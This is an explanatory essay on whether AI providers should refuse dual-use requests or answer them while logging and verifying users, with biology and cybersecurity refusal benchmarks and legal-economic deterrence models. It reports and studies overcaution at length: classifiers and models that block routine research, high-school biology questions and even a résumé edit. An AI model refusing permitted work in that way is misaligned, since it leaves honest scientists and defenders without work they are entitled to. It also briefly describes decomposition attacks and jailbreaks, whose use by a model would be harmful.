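# Refusing dual-use AI requests, or answering them and keeping a record of who asked

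## What are the options when a request could be harmless or dangerous?

Some requests to an AI system are dual-use, meaning that the answer serves both legitimate and harmful ends, so its danger depends on who asks and why. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". Someone who maintains open-source software might ask this to fix its flaws before anyone exploits them. An attacker could download the same code and make the same request while looking for a way into the computers that run it. The system would receive identical files and wording from both people, and the correct answer to both would be the same list of flaws.

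The provider, the company that runs the AI system, cannot tell the maintainer from the intruder by reading their requests more carefully. It could ask for a reason, but the intruder can claim to be the maintainer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) identifies this as the core of the problem, since whatever a model can infer about a user's purpose comes from the user, who can make it up. The paper's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it. An attacker can also avoid asking anything alarming by splitting a plainly harmful question into a series of mundane ones, which is known as a decomposition attack.

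Whether a model answers a request still depends a good deal on the wording, which is easy to change. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, print two prompts that ask for the same figures on setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's model o3 worked out the numbers when the prompt read like an engineering exercise and refused when it began "Tell me how to". This is a single pair, chosen as an illustration. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested the same weakness more widely, with 115 ambiguous tasks, five wordings of each, and 20 models. In about a quarter of cases, a model gave safe answers to some wordings of a task and unsafe answers to others. An AI model wrote the prompts and another graded the answers, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain.

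### Two kinds of error

Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request, and under-refusal means answering a malicious one. Any rule that looks only at the text will make one of these errors with the two people above, either refusing the maintainer or answering the intruder. As Wybitul points out, better defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards, do not help here, since the intruder has only asked an ordinary question.

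How much an under-refusal matters depends on uplift, the part of a harm that depends on the AI's answer, beyond what the person could have done without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the AI) / (performance of people without it)

The people without the AI still have search engines, documentation and other common tools. A ratio of 1 means the AI adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If they cannot do the task at all without the AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a separate warning flag. If an intruder would have found the same flaw that afternoon with a free scanning tool, the ratio is close to 1 and refusing him achieves very little.

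Uplift also depends on who is asking. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but a lack of expertise and practical skill still holds them back. Organised groups can do more with the same answer because they can pool skills and equipment. States gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, though a modest gain may matter more in absolute terms when specialist staff and laboratories are ready to use it. Insiders are hard to screen for because they already hold the credentials that a check would look for.

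### Answering and keeping a record

The alternative to refusing is traceable compliance, which means answering a request while keeping evidence that can later tie the answer to an account or a person. Three techniques produce this evidence, and a provider can combine them.

Logging means keeping requests and answers, linked to an account, for a set time. Watermarking means hiding a signal in the output that someone can later use to identify its source. If text from the AI system turns up on a criminal forum, a log is useful only to someone who already knows where to look, while a watermark stays in the text unless someone removes it.

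Identity binding links an account to a verified person or organisation. Without it, a log may lead only to a pseudonym. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe identity binding for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The first step is to authenticate an identity, and the second is to link it to the agent or its actions. They compare this to the licence plates and registries that connect cars to drivers. They stress that the identity need not be public, since a provider or an intermediary can hold it and release it only to authorised parties, for instance for legal action. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes OpenAI's identity check as a photo of a government-issued ID that an outside company, Persona, processes.

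### From a plain answer to a refusal

Refusing a request and answering it while recording who asked are two of several possible responses. The table lists the responses from most permissive to strictest and shows what each of the two people receives.

| Response | The maintainer | The intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | The list of flaws | The list of flaws |
| Logged answer | The list, and an entry in a log | The list, and an entry that may lead back to him |
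| Answer to verified users only | The list, once she has proved who she is | Nothing, unless he passes the check too |
| Partial answer, or answer from a weaker model | General advice or a poorer list | The same |
| Refusal to everyone | Nothing | Nothing |

Only verification distinguishes harmless requesters from dangerous ones when they ask. Logging makes it possible to tell them apart later, if someone has reason to check the log, while refusals and partial answers treat both groups the same way throughout.

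The options are only roughly in order of strictness, because how strict each one is depends on who is asking. A competent researcher in a country that issues no suitable certificate may find it harder to get an answer reserved for verified users than a partial answer. Wybitul admits that credentials that are not available everywhere could shut out legitimate scientists.

Partial answers seem like a natural compromise between answering and refusing, and OpenAI has built a training method around them. Yuan and colleagues taught models to choose among a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that points to something safer. The reward for each answer during training was its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1, so a clearly unsafe answer received no reward however helpful it was. OpenAI compared two models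 that differed only in their safety training, using around 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic. The model trained with the new method was more helpful than the one trained to refuse. It was also safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

Keeping an answer general does not reliably make it safe, however. Uppaal and colleagues sorted answers to dual-use prompts by type, and their grader judged 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the answers that simply did what the user asked. This does not show that vagueness makes answers less safe, because each model chose when to stay general and may have done so on the riskier prompts. Even so, an answer that leaves out the steps can still reveal how a thing works or where its weak points are. The unsafe rate was much lower, at 19%, for answers that first turned the request into a safer task and then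 dealt with that task concretely. But a safer task may be of no use to the maintainer, who wanted to find the flaws in her own code.

The provider can instead hand the request to a less capable model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, lists this among the possible responses to suspected misuse. The paper notes that the developer also learns how malicious users behave, because the conversation continues. This assumes that the weaker model is incapable of large-scale harm and that those users do not change their behaviour when the model is switched.

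A provider can use different rows of the table for different requests. Wybitul proposes using a classifier, a separate automated system that flags or blocks some requests or answers, to sort the model's output into risk categories. If the classifier is confident that an answer belongs to a restricted category, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would give them access. If the classification is uncertain, the system may answer with closer logging.

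Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used nearly all of these options in one launch, described in its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Classifiers passed flagged requests from Fable 5 to a weaker model, selected organisations got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and the company kept all traffic on both models for 30 days. Providers still have to decide which option suits which requests, and in particular which requests they now refuse but could instead answer while keeping a record.

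Answering a request only for verified users affects honest users differently depending on how the provider handled it before. They lose nothing if the provider used to refuse it, because they can go through the check or go without an answer, as before. If the provider used to answer it freely, every honest user loses some time and privacy. Wybitul draws this distinction and considers the first change a strict improvement, provided that the check is hard enough to keep most adversaries out.

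### What a record could do about harm

A refusal works by withholding something. A record withholds nothing, so it has to reduce harm by some other route, and there are two.

A record of who asked may deter people from making dangerous requests. Shah and colleagues observe that societies prevent deliberate severe harm partly by making it impossible, as when police intercept an attack, and partly by making it undesirable, as when the threat of prison deters people. A record can work in the second way, but only on people who know it exists and expect it to identify them. An intruder who believes his account is untraceable will still make the request.

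Keeping a record of who asked may also let someone stop or punish the user afterwards. A user who gets a list of software flaws usually has more work to do before breaking in, and some of it may pass through the same account. One reason Anthropic gives for its 30-day retention is that some attacks are spread across many requests, none of which need look suspicious on its own. When Anthropic suspects a breach of its usage policy, it may warn the user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. These measures act on the account, but punishing the person also requires a name, which identity binding can provide.

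A record of who asked helps investigators after an incident, but it does nothing for the victims if one answer was enough to cause irreversible damage. Wybitul expects identity checks, at a cost of under $2 per user, to deter misuse and to provide an audit trail for investigations. His paper is a proposal and does not measure how well the checks would do either.

### From controlling the model to checking the user

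The idea of governing a model through the terms of access to it goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). At the time, developers who were worried about misuse mostly debated whether to publish a model or withhold it. Shevlane argued that partial disclosure doesn't work for practical know-how, because users learn either too little to use the technology or enough to use it for anything. He proposed keeping the model on the developer's servers and letting people use it remotely. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3. Approved users reached it over the internet, and OpenAI could monitor how they used it and block those who broke the rules. As a precedent from outside AI, he cited laboratories that print DNA to order and screen the orders.

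Shevlane distinguished controls built into the software from controls built into the procedure for getting access. A developer who does not want a model to diagnose illnesses could strip medical text from its training data, or could vet users and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. Training a model to refuse is a software control, while logs and identity checks are part of the access procedure. He already envisioned tiers of access for different types of user. He also addressed the objection that such controls give developers a great deal of power, answering that governments or independent bodies could set the rules.

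For some years the large providers relied mainly on the model to refuse dangerous requests. Yuan and colleagues recall that OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour was effectively binary, with the model refusing outright any prompt that came too close to seeking instructions for wrongdoing. In 2026, checks on users became more important. In February OpenAI conceded that restrictions meant to prevent harm had created friction for people doing security work in good faith, and it began a trial of trusted access, a programme that gives verified users answers that others do not get. By April the company had written in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and depends on the user as well. It named "know your customer" (KYC) checks as one way to decide who gets more access. These checks come from banking, where a bank must establish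 who a customer is before serving them.

Axios's *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* summed up the change as fewer limits on what models can do and more checks on who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Anthropic was then far more selective, admitting about 40 organisations to its strongest model. It has since moved some way in the same direction. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says that anyone can use the version with strong safeguards, and that organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the other through verification programmes.

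More permissive answers may come with less privacy. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit zero data retention for users of its more permissive models. Under zero data retention, a provider doesn't keep requests or answers after it responds.

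## What does refusing cost, and who pays?

When a model refuses an honest user, the user loses an answer and sometimes the whole task it was part of. How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the kind of work. The best measurements come from biology, where several groups measured over-refusal and under-refusal together in 2026.

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 542 questions to 52 models from ten developers, asking each question ten times. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions and sorted them by danger. The 249 most dangerous deal with catastrophic harm, such as how to get around DNA order screening. Another 149 deal with dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses. The other 144 are harmless, though many concern sensitive subjects such as virology or bioweapons.

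Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous and dual-use questions, more than any other model, but it also refused 23.7% of the harmless ones, the worst result on harmless questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, and the strictest models went wrong mainly on questions close to a dangerous subject. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that over-refusal is, for now, a problem of a minority of models. Newer scores look similar. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam scored 64.6% on the questions it should refuse, second among 13 models, and handled 97.2% of the harmless ones correctly.

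SecureBio's conclusion is too optimistic for dual-use requests. BioTIER counts a refusal of the 149 dual-use questions as correct, because it tests a policy for the general public. Marshall and colleagues themselves think verified scientists should get answers to those questions. If a virologist the provider hasn't verified asks one, she doesn't get an answer she needs, and the same refusal raises the model's safety score on BioTIER.

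### Refusals in real research tasks

Scientists also give AI agents whole tasks with data attached, and refusal rates for these can be much higher. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that conceal a hazard. One routine task is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. One invented task is a request for help producing an unnamed protein, and an agent could notice that the protein is toxic only by examining the sequence in the attached file. The team tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, in 16 combinations of model and agent software.

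These combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, which can block a request before the model works on it. With GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the filters react to surface wording in both kinds of task.

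The routine tasks are full of words like "pathogen", while the experts wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid them. The comparison therefore tests the filters where they are weakest and is less informative about ordinary use. Wintermute and colleagues also accept that a provider might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. The authors work for biotechnology companies with an interest in such agents, and one of them, Patrick Boyle, describes his daily experience with frontier AI as "one of frustration" in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*.

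*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) controlled for wording by presenting 47 protein-design requests in three versions each, with the same task but a different target. The benign version concerns a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a serious pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. On the benign version, Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6% and GPT-5.5 57.9%, while 13 of the 19 models refused 6% or less. The benchmark also included 15 openly harmful requests as a check. Seven models refused these every time, and three almost never did.

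| Test | Models | Legitimate requests refused | Dangerous requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | 52 | 0% to 23.7% | 3.6% to 94.4%, counting dual-use questions as dangerous |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 10, in 16 combinations | 7% to 74% | 38% to 99% |
| RefusalBench | 19 | 0% to 91.5% | 0% to 98.7%, on the 15 openly harmful requests |

Opus 4.7 refused 21.3% of the harmless questions in BioTIER and 76.6% of the benign requests in RefusalBench. The most likely reason is that BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly short and conceptual, whereas RefusalBench's requests are for working designs. Refusal rates also varied by task within RefusalBench, where Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of benign requests to design an enzyme. A protein engineer may therefore find a model useless even though a student with a question about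 proteins will seldom notice its filter.

Some of this over-refusal buys no safety. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model separates the risk levels with Youden's J:

J = (share of dual-use requests refused) − (share of benign requests refused)

A model scores 0 on the index, J, if it refuses everything or nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 refused all the dual-use requests and a third of the benign ones, for a J of 0.667. Its successor, Opus 4.7, had no room to improve on the dual-use requests, but its benign refusals more than doubled and its J fell to 0.234. Grok 4.20 did best at 0.787, refusing 81.7% of dual-use requests and 3.0% of benign ones. The index has the same flaw as BioTIER, because it rewards refusing a dual-use request even when it comes from a scientist who wants a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin.

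When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, the share of questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly refused had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its refusals of harmless questions had barely changed. GPT-5.5 had become 15 points more permissive over a similar period. Providers adjust their filters within weeks, so any of these rates may be out of date.

Even a low refusal rate can make many of an agent's tasks fail, since one refusal can end a task of many steps. If an agent meets a refusal with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, it completes n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2% per step, a 30-step task would finish only about 55% of the time. Real refusals cluster by subject rather than occurring independently, so the share of tasks that fail this way will vary widely between laboratories, from almost none to a large share.

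### How Anthropic blocked biology on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately accepted a lot of over-refusal when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers handed most requests related to biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, whereas earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. Anthropic said it went further because well-resourced groups might try to use the model for dangerous research, and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5, the same underlying model, outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

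The company said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but most sessions have nothing to do with biology. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test of 120 multiple-choice exam questions, better indicates how the safeguards affected biologists. The system blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one on natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 on virology. It blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test is small and covers a single configuration, but chance is unlikely to explain why the system blocked every high-school biology question.

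Complaints came quickly. Silicon Canals reported that journalists who asked what mitochondria are got their answer from the weaker model. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, said the classifier flagged practically the first message of new coding sessions. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes a more serious case. Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program for analysing gene activity, and wanted to rewrite it in another programming language. He prepared detailed instructions for Fable 5, which rejected them at once and offered to pass them to Opus 4.8. He lost time and the use of a better tool, but salmon was eventually rewritten.

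The Register updated *It blocked us at 'hello'* with Anthropic's reply that it was working to reduce false positives in biological research. US export controls then took Fable 5 offline for a couple of weeks, and the broad biology blocks were still in place when it returned.

Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had knowingly blocked almost all biology queries because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. It had since rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on them. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, fell by about 85%. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then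 Opus 5.

Judging by that figure, Anthropic is now willing to answer most of what the first classifier caught. The change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Anthropic says the model "isn't yet usable" for professional biology research and drug development. Another round of rewriting may not help scientists in these fields much, because their requests are dual-use. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. For such work, Anthropic intends to rely on verifying the scientists instead.

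The blocks had side effects too. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Access versus catastrophe'* that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes independent evaluators searching logs to find out which of the two models had answered. In June, biologists who accepted Anthropic's 30-day retention often got only an answer from Opus 4.8, which had already been available.

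### What security defenders lose

There is less evidence for security work. Fable 5's cyber classifiers cover a broad range of offensive tasks, and in Anthropic's tests they kept the model from making any progress on them. This is a problem for penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The model's system card gives some idea of how much they lose. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, because flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on skills such as writing exploits. A defender without access to Mythos 5 is therefore limited to roughly what Opus 4.8 can do.

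Textbook questions fared better, and the anonymous exam test found no blocks on 15 questions about computer security. But a user filed a bug report because Fable 5 would not help edit an application security architect's résumé, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Together with OpenAI's admission in February that its restrictions had hindered good-faith security work, these reports show that refusals get in defenders' way, though not how often legitimate requests fail.

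### Can the content of a request settle the matter?

If so much over-refusal comes from surface wording, a provider could try to judge requests by their substance. Linder, Segal and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, an AI security company, propose a way to do this in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026). In their opening example, a user asks a model to use a set of cloud credentials to search all the storage they unlock for files with names containing words like "password", download those files and delete the past day's activity logs. Three leading models refused this request with one introduction and complied with another, although the requested actions were identical.

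Linder and colleagues want providers to ignore the introduction and rate the requested actions on five properties. The last column shows how their experts rated the example.

| Property | What it measures | Credential search |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Moderate |
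| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve someone's security | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Low |

Contribution and risk describe the possible harm, while defensive benefit and frequency describe what honest users would lose if refused. Technical complexity affects both, because an answer that would take an expert to work out is more help to an unskilled attacker and to a small firm with no security staff. Each provider chooses its thresholds. The strictest sample policy allows an answer only if the offensive risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate.

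This would help somewhat with the case of the maintainer and the intruder. Linder and colleagues rate a scan for common vulnerabilities as a minimal contribution to an attack. They rate the contribution as meaningful if the user also wants a working exploit, and as close to complete if the model is to find targets online and run the exploit against them. A provider could reasonably answer the first request and refuse the last. But wherever it draws the line, it will treat the maintainer and the intruder the same way when they ask for the same thing.

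The strictest policy would also hurt honest users. The paper compares two requests for making a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. Older classifications of attack techniques treat them alike, but the experts rated the Windows request as less risky and quite common among legitimate users. However, they gave both requests the lowest score for defensive benefit, so the strictest policy would refuse both, even if an ordinary administrator asked the Windows question.

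Linder and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their framework. It rates each request in isolation, which leaves it open to decomposition attacks like the one in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Experts rated the prompts by hand and sometimes disagreed, and the researchers offer no automatic method. They call the ratings of legitimate frequency highly subjective and think real usage data should replace them. The framework also rates advising a user on an action the same as carrying it out, though a provider may want to treat the two differently. As one extension, they suggest varying the policy according to how thoroughly the provider has verified the user.

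Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that the dangerous part is often missing from the request. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious addresses.

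They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual material involving children, which is harmful however it is used. They first listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, then corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person depicted has consented. They still consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes worthwhile, because honest users lose much less from it than they would from a refusal to write emails. A provider can therefore refuse even when the model lacks context, but it has to refuse everyone who asks, so it should first consider how many honest people that includes and what they would lose.

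The two papers conflict less than they appear to. A provider can learn a good deal about the possible harm by rating an exploit, which is dangerous in itself, but very little by rating a polite email, which is dangerous only because of what comes after it. Biology has cases of both sorts. In BioSecBench-Refusal, any agent that looked in the attached file could find the toxic protein. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge the tasks instead of performing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous ones, up from 13%. The gain and the sample were both small, and recognising a toxin still doesn't establish whether the user is a pharmacologist or plans to poison someone.

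Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is now weaker. They argued that information about making pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard steps for a would-be bioterrorist were in the laboratory. In a randomised trial that Marshall and colleagues cite, AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' overall performance on virology-related laboratory work, which gives the argument some support. But in August 2026 Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is right, refusing prevents more harm than it did in 2024, though the model has no more information about who is asking.

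### The case for refusing anyway

A refusal works the same way whether an account is anonymous, stolen or owned by a foreign intelligence service. The provider doesn't need to know anyone's name, so honest users don't have to submit identity documents. No one has to read logs, trace a suspect or persuade a court. Narayanan and Kapoor expect misuse to be easier to spot afterwards than to prevent in the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and may have a real attack as evidence. But they wrote that there was no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked.

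The strongest reason to refuse is that some harm cannot be undone. Anthropic defends its biology blocks by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The threat of a closed account would do little to deter a state. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, while the benefits to defenders build up over many ordinary requests. Refusal is easiest to justify when a request could contribute to one of those rare disasters and few honest people need to make it.

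A refusal prevents harm only if the person can't get the answer another way, and the evidence on that is mixed. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5's safeguards in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, although Anthropic says that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. People whom Fable 5 refuses can also try a more permissive model. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 BioTIER questions that models are supposed to refuse, though Marshall and colleagues did not check whether those answers were accurate or would help anyone do harm. The provider also has to recognise the danger before it can refuse, and even the strictest combination in BioSecBench-Refusal let through 38% of the concealed hazards. A provider that relies on refusal alone would have no record of who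 received those answers.

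## When is it better to punish misuse afterwards than to prevent it beforehand?

A state can protect its drinking water by fencing off a reservoir, or it can leave the reservoir open and punish anyone who pollutes it. The economist Steven Shavell uses this example in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003). Refusing a dual-use request is like putting up the fence, which also keeps out people who only want to walk by the water. Answering and keeping a record is like leaving the reservoir open and relying on the police to find polluters. Shavell and others have worked out when each approach does better, and much of their reasoning applies to AI providers.

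### What an offender expects to lose

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits like everyone else. In his account, someone commits an offence if it promises more than he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. The expected value of the offence to him is

EU = a·U(Y − f) + (1 − a)·U(Y)

Y is what the offender gains, including any satisfaction from the act, f is the punishment converted into money, a is the probability of conviction, and U is the value he places on each outcome. If he is indifferent to risk, he only has to compare Y with the expected sanction, a × f.

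Suppose an intruder expects to make $50,000 from breaking into a company's computers. If he has a 5% chance of being convicted, the punishment must be as bad for him as losing $1 million to offset the gain. If the chance is 50%, it only has to be as bad as losing $100,000. A record of who asked can raise the chance of conviction, but it does little to make the punishment more severe, since a provider can close an account but only a court can send anyone to prison.

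Making punishments harsher usually costs a state less than catching more offenders. Becker worked out that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a state would save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very harshly. He saw something like this in the English-speaking countries of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which combined severe sentences with a low chance of capture. But people with experience of the courts commonly held that the probability of conviction matters more than the punishment, which in Becker's model is true of offenders who like risk. *Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) similarly reports that offenders who were interviewed paid far more attention to the immediate chance of getting caught than to what might happen later. If they are right, tracing affects the more important part of the expected sanction, which is the chance of getting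 caught.

### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell compared two ways of controlling accidents: making people pay for the harm they cause, and regulating them in advance. Which is better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether that person would escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For dual-use requests, the provider takes the regulator's place and the user is the person who may cause harm.

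The user knows what he wants the answer for and the provider does not, which favours punishing misuse afterwards. Shavell gives the example of a state that cannot tell whether a man carrying a gun will threaten anyone, and so may do better to punish people who brandish guns than to ban carrying them. Prevention is favoured when the authority knows more about the danger. If only the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer, the threat of punishment will not stop a farmer from using it. A provider may likewise know more than a student about what could go wrong with a modified virus. Keeping a log would not prevent that kind of accident. A refusal would, and so might a simple warning, which Shavell mentions as an alternative.

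Someone is judgment-proof if they have too little money to compensate their victims fully. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), on liability for advanced AI, cites strong evidence from environmental law that being judgment-proof weakens the incentive to be careful, and notes that even large firms can be judgment-proof. Many individual hackers would be, since someone who owns little more than a laptop can cause millions of dollars in losses. Prison is a threat even to people with no money, but it uses public resources, whereas a fine only transfers money. Offenders' limited ability to pay therefore counts against tracing whenever the possible harm is large.

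A polluter whom nobody can identify has little reason to fear punishment, and Shavell concludes that prevention, such as a fence, may then be the best method. Users of an AI system are in a similar position if the provider keeps no record of them. Identity binding makes the biggest difference here, because it can link an anonymous account to a named person who can be taken to court. It doesn't help if the name is false, if the offender lives where no court will pursue him, or if nobody connects the harm with an AI system.

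Punishing harm can be cheap to administer, because most risky acts cause no harm and the authorities can ignore them. Preventing bad driving, by contrast, would take a police officer in every car, which Shavell calls absurdly expensive. AI providers, however, can use a classifier to read every request automatically, so refusing costs them little, and honest users bear most of the burden. Tracing takes a little effort for everyone who goes through verification and much more effort in the few cases that someone investigates.

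The public pays for many investigations of misuse. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that enforcement after the fact should remain the main way of dealing with illegal uses of AI, but that leaving the whole burden to the government, and so to taxpayers, would be unjust.

Shavell thought societies mostly choose sensibly between the two approaches. They leave typical accidents to the courts and directly restrict activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. By the same reasoning, a provider would answer most requests about ordinary software flaws and keep a record of who asked, but refuse requests for help making a pathogen spread more easily.

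A society can also use both approaches for the same activity. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell shows that combining regulation with liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and some people who cause harm escape a lawsuit or cannot pay.

### Why very large harms are different

The harm from misuse can exceed any penalty a court can impose. If courts convict half of all offenders, they must fine each convicted offender twice the harm he caused for the expected fine to equal that harm. For an attack that does $100 million of damage, the fine would be $200 million, which almost nobody has. A court can at most take everything an offender owns and imprison him for life, so someone who plans to poison a whole city may face the same sentence as someone who plans to poison one building.

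The threat of punishment can still deter people below that ceiling. In Becker's formula, a penalty deters when it outweighs the offender's gain, however much harm the crime does to others. Ten years in prison may deter a thief who stands to make $50,000, even if his attack would cost other people a thousand times as much. The threat is weakest against people whose gain grows with the harm, such as a terrorist who wants as many deaths as possible, and against people who don't expect to survive to face trial. If deterrence fails in these cases, no punishment comes close to making up for the loss.

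A provider can partly overcome the limit on how severely someone can be punished by acting on a suspicious request instead of waiting for harm. Shavell distinguishes penalties for an act from penalties for its consequences. In his example, an act brings someone a gain of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the penalty comes only when harm occurs, it deters only people who own at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is worth 50. If a penalty is certain to follow the act itself, it deters anyone who owns at least 50. Closing an account after a suspicious request, or reporting its owner to the police, penalizes the act. These penalties may be much milder than a long prison sentence, but the provider can impose them before anyone gets hurt.

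### A model of the choice

A provider can compare its options by estimating what each is worth per request, on average. Let p be the share of requests that are malicious, B the benefit of an answer to an honest user, and H the harm a malicious user does. Uplift enters as u, the share of that harm that depends on the AI's answer. If people do twice as well with the AI as without it, and harm rises in proportion, then u is one half. A refusal that works perfectly is worth 0, since nobody gains or loses anything, and an answer without any record is worth

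Plain answer = (1 − p)B − p·u·H

Tracing reduces both the benefit and the harm. A share q of honest users never get through verification, and the others lose c in time and privacy. A share d of malicious users stay away, and the provider stops a share i of the rest before they do harm.

Traced answer = (1 − p)(1 − q)(B − c) − p·u·H·(1 − d)(1 − i)

Punishment after the event comes into the model mainly through d, since the prospect of prison may keep some people from trying.

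Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 1,000 is malicious, B is 10, H is 20,000 and u is 0.5. The expected harm of a plain answer is 0.001 × 0.5 × 20,000 = 10, which almost exactly cancels the expected benefit of 9.99. If verification drives away a fifth of honest users and reduces the benefit to each of the others by 1, the expected benefit falls to 7.19. If half the malicious users also stay away and the provider stops 40% of the rest, 30% of the harm remains, or 3. The traced answer is then worth about 4.2.

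| Case | Plain answer | Traced answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | −0.01 | +4.2 | 0 |
| Harm ten times larger | −90.0 | −22.8 | 0 |
| Weak tracing (d and i both 0.05) | −0.01 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Weak tracing, and refusal lets 30% of malicious requests through | −0.01 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
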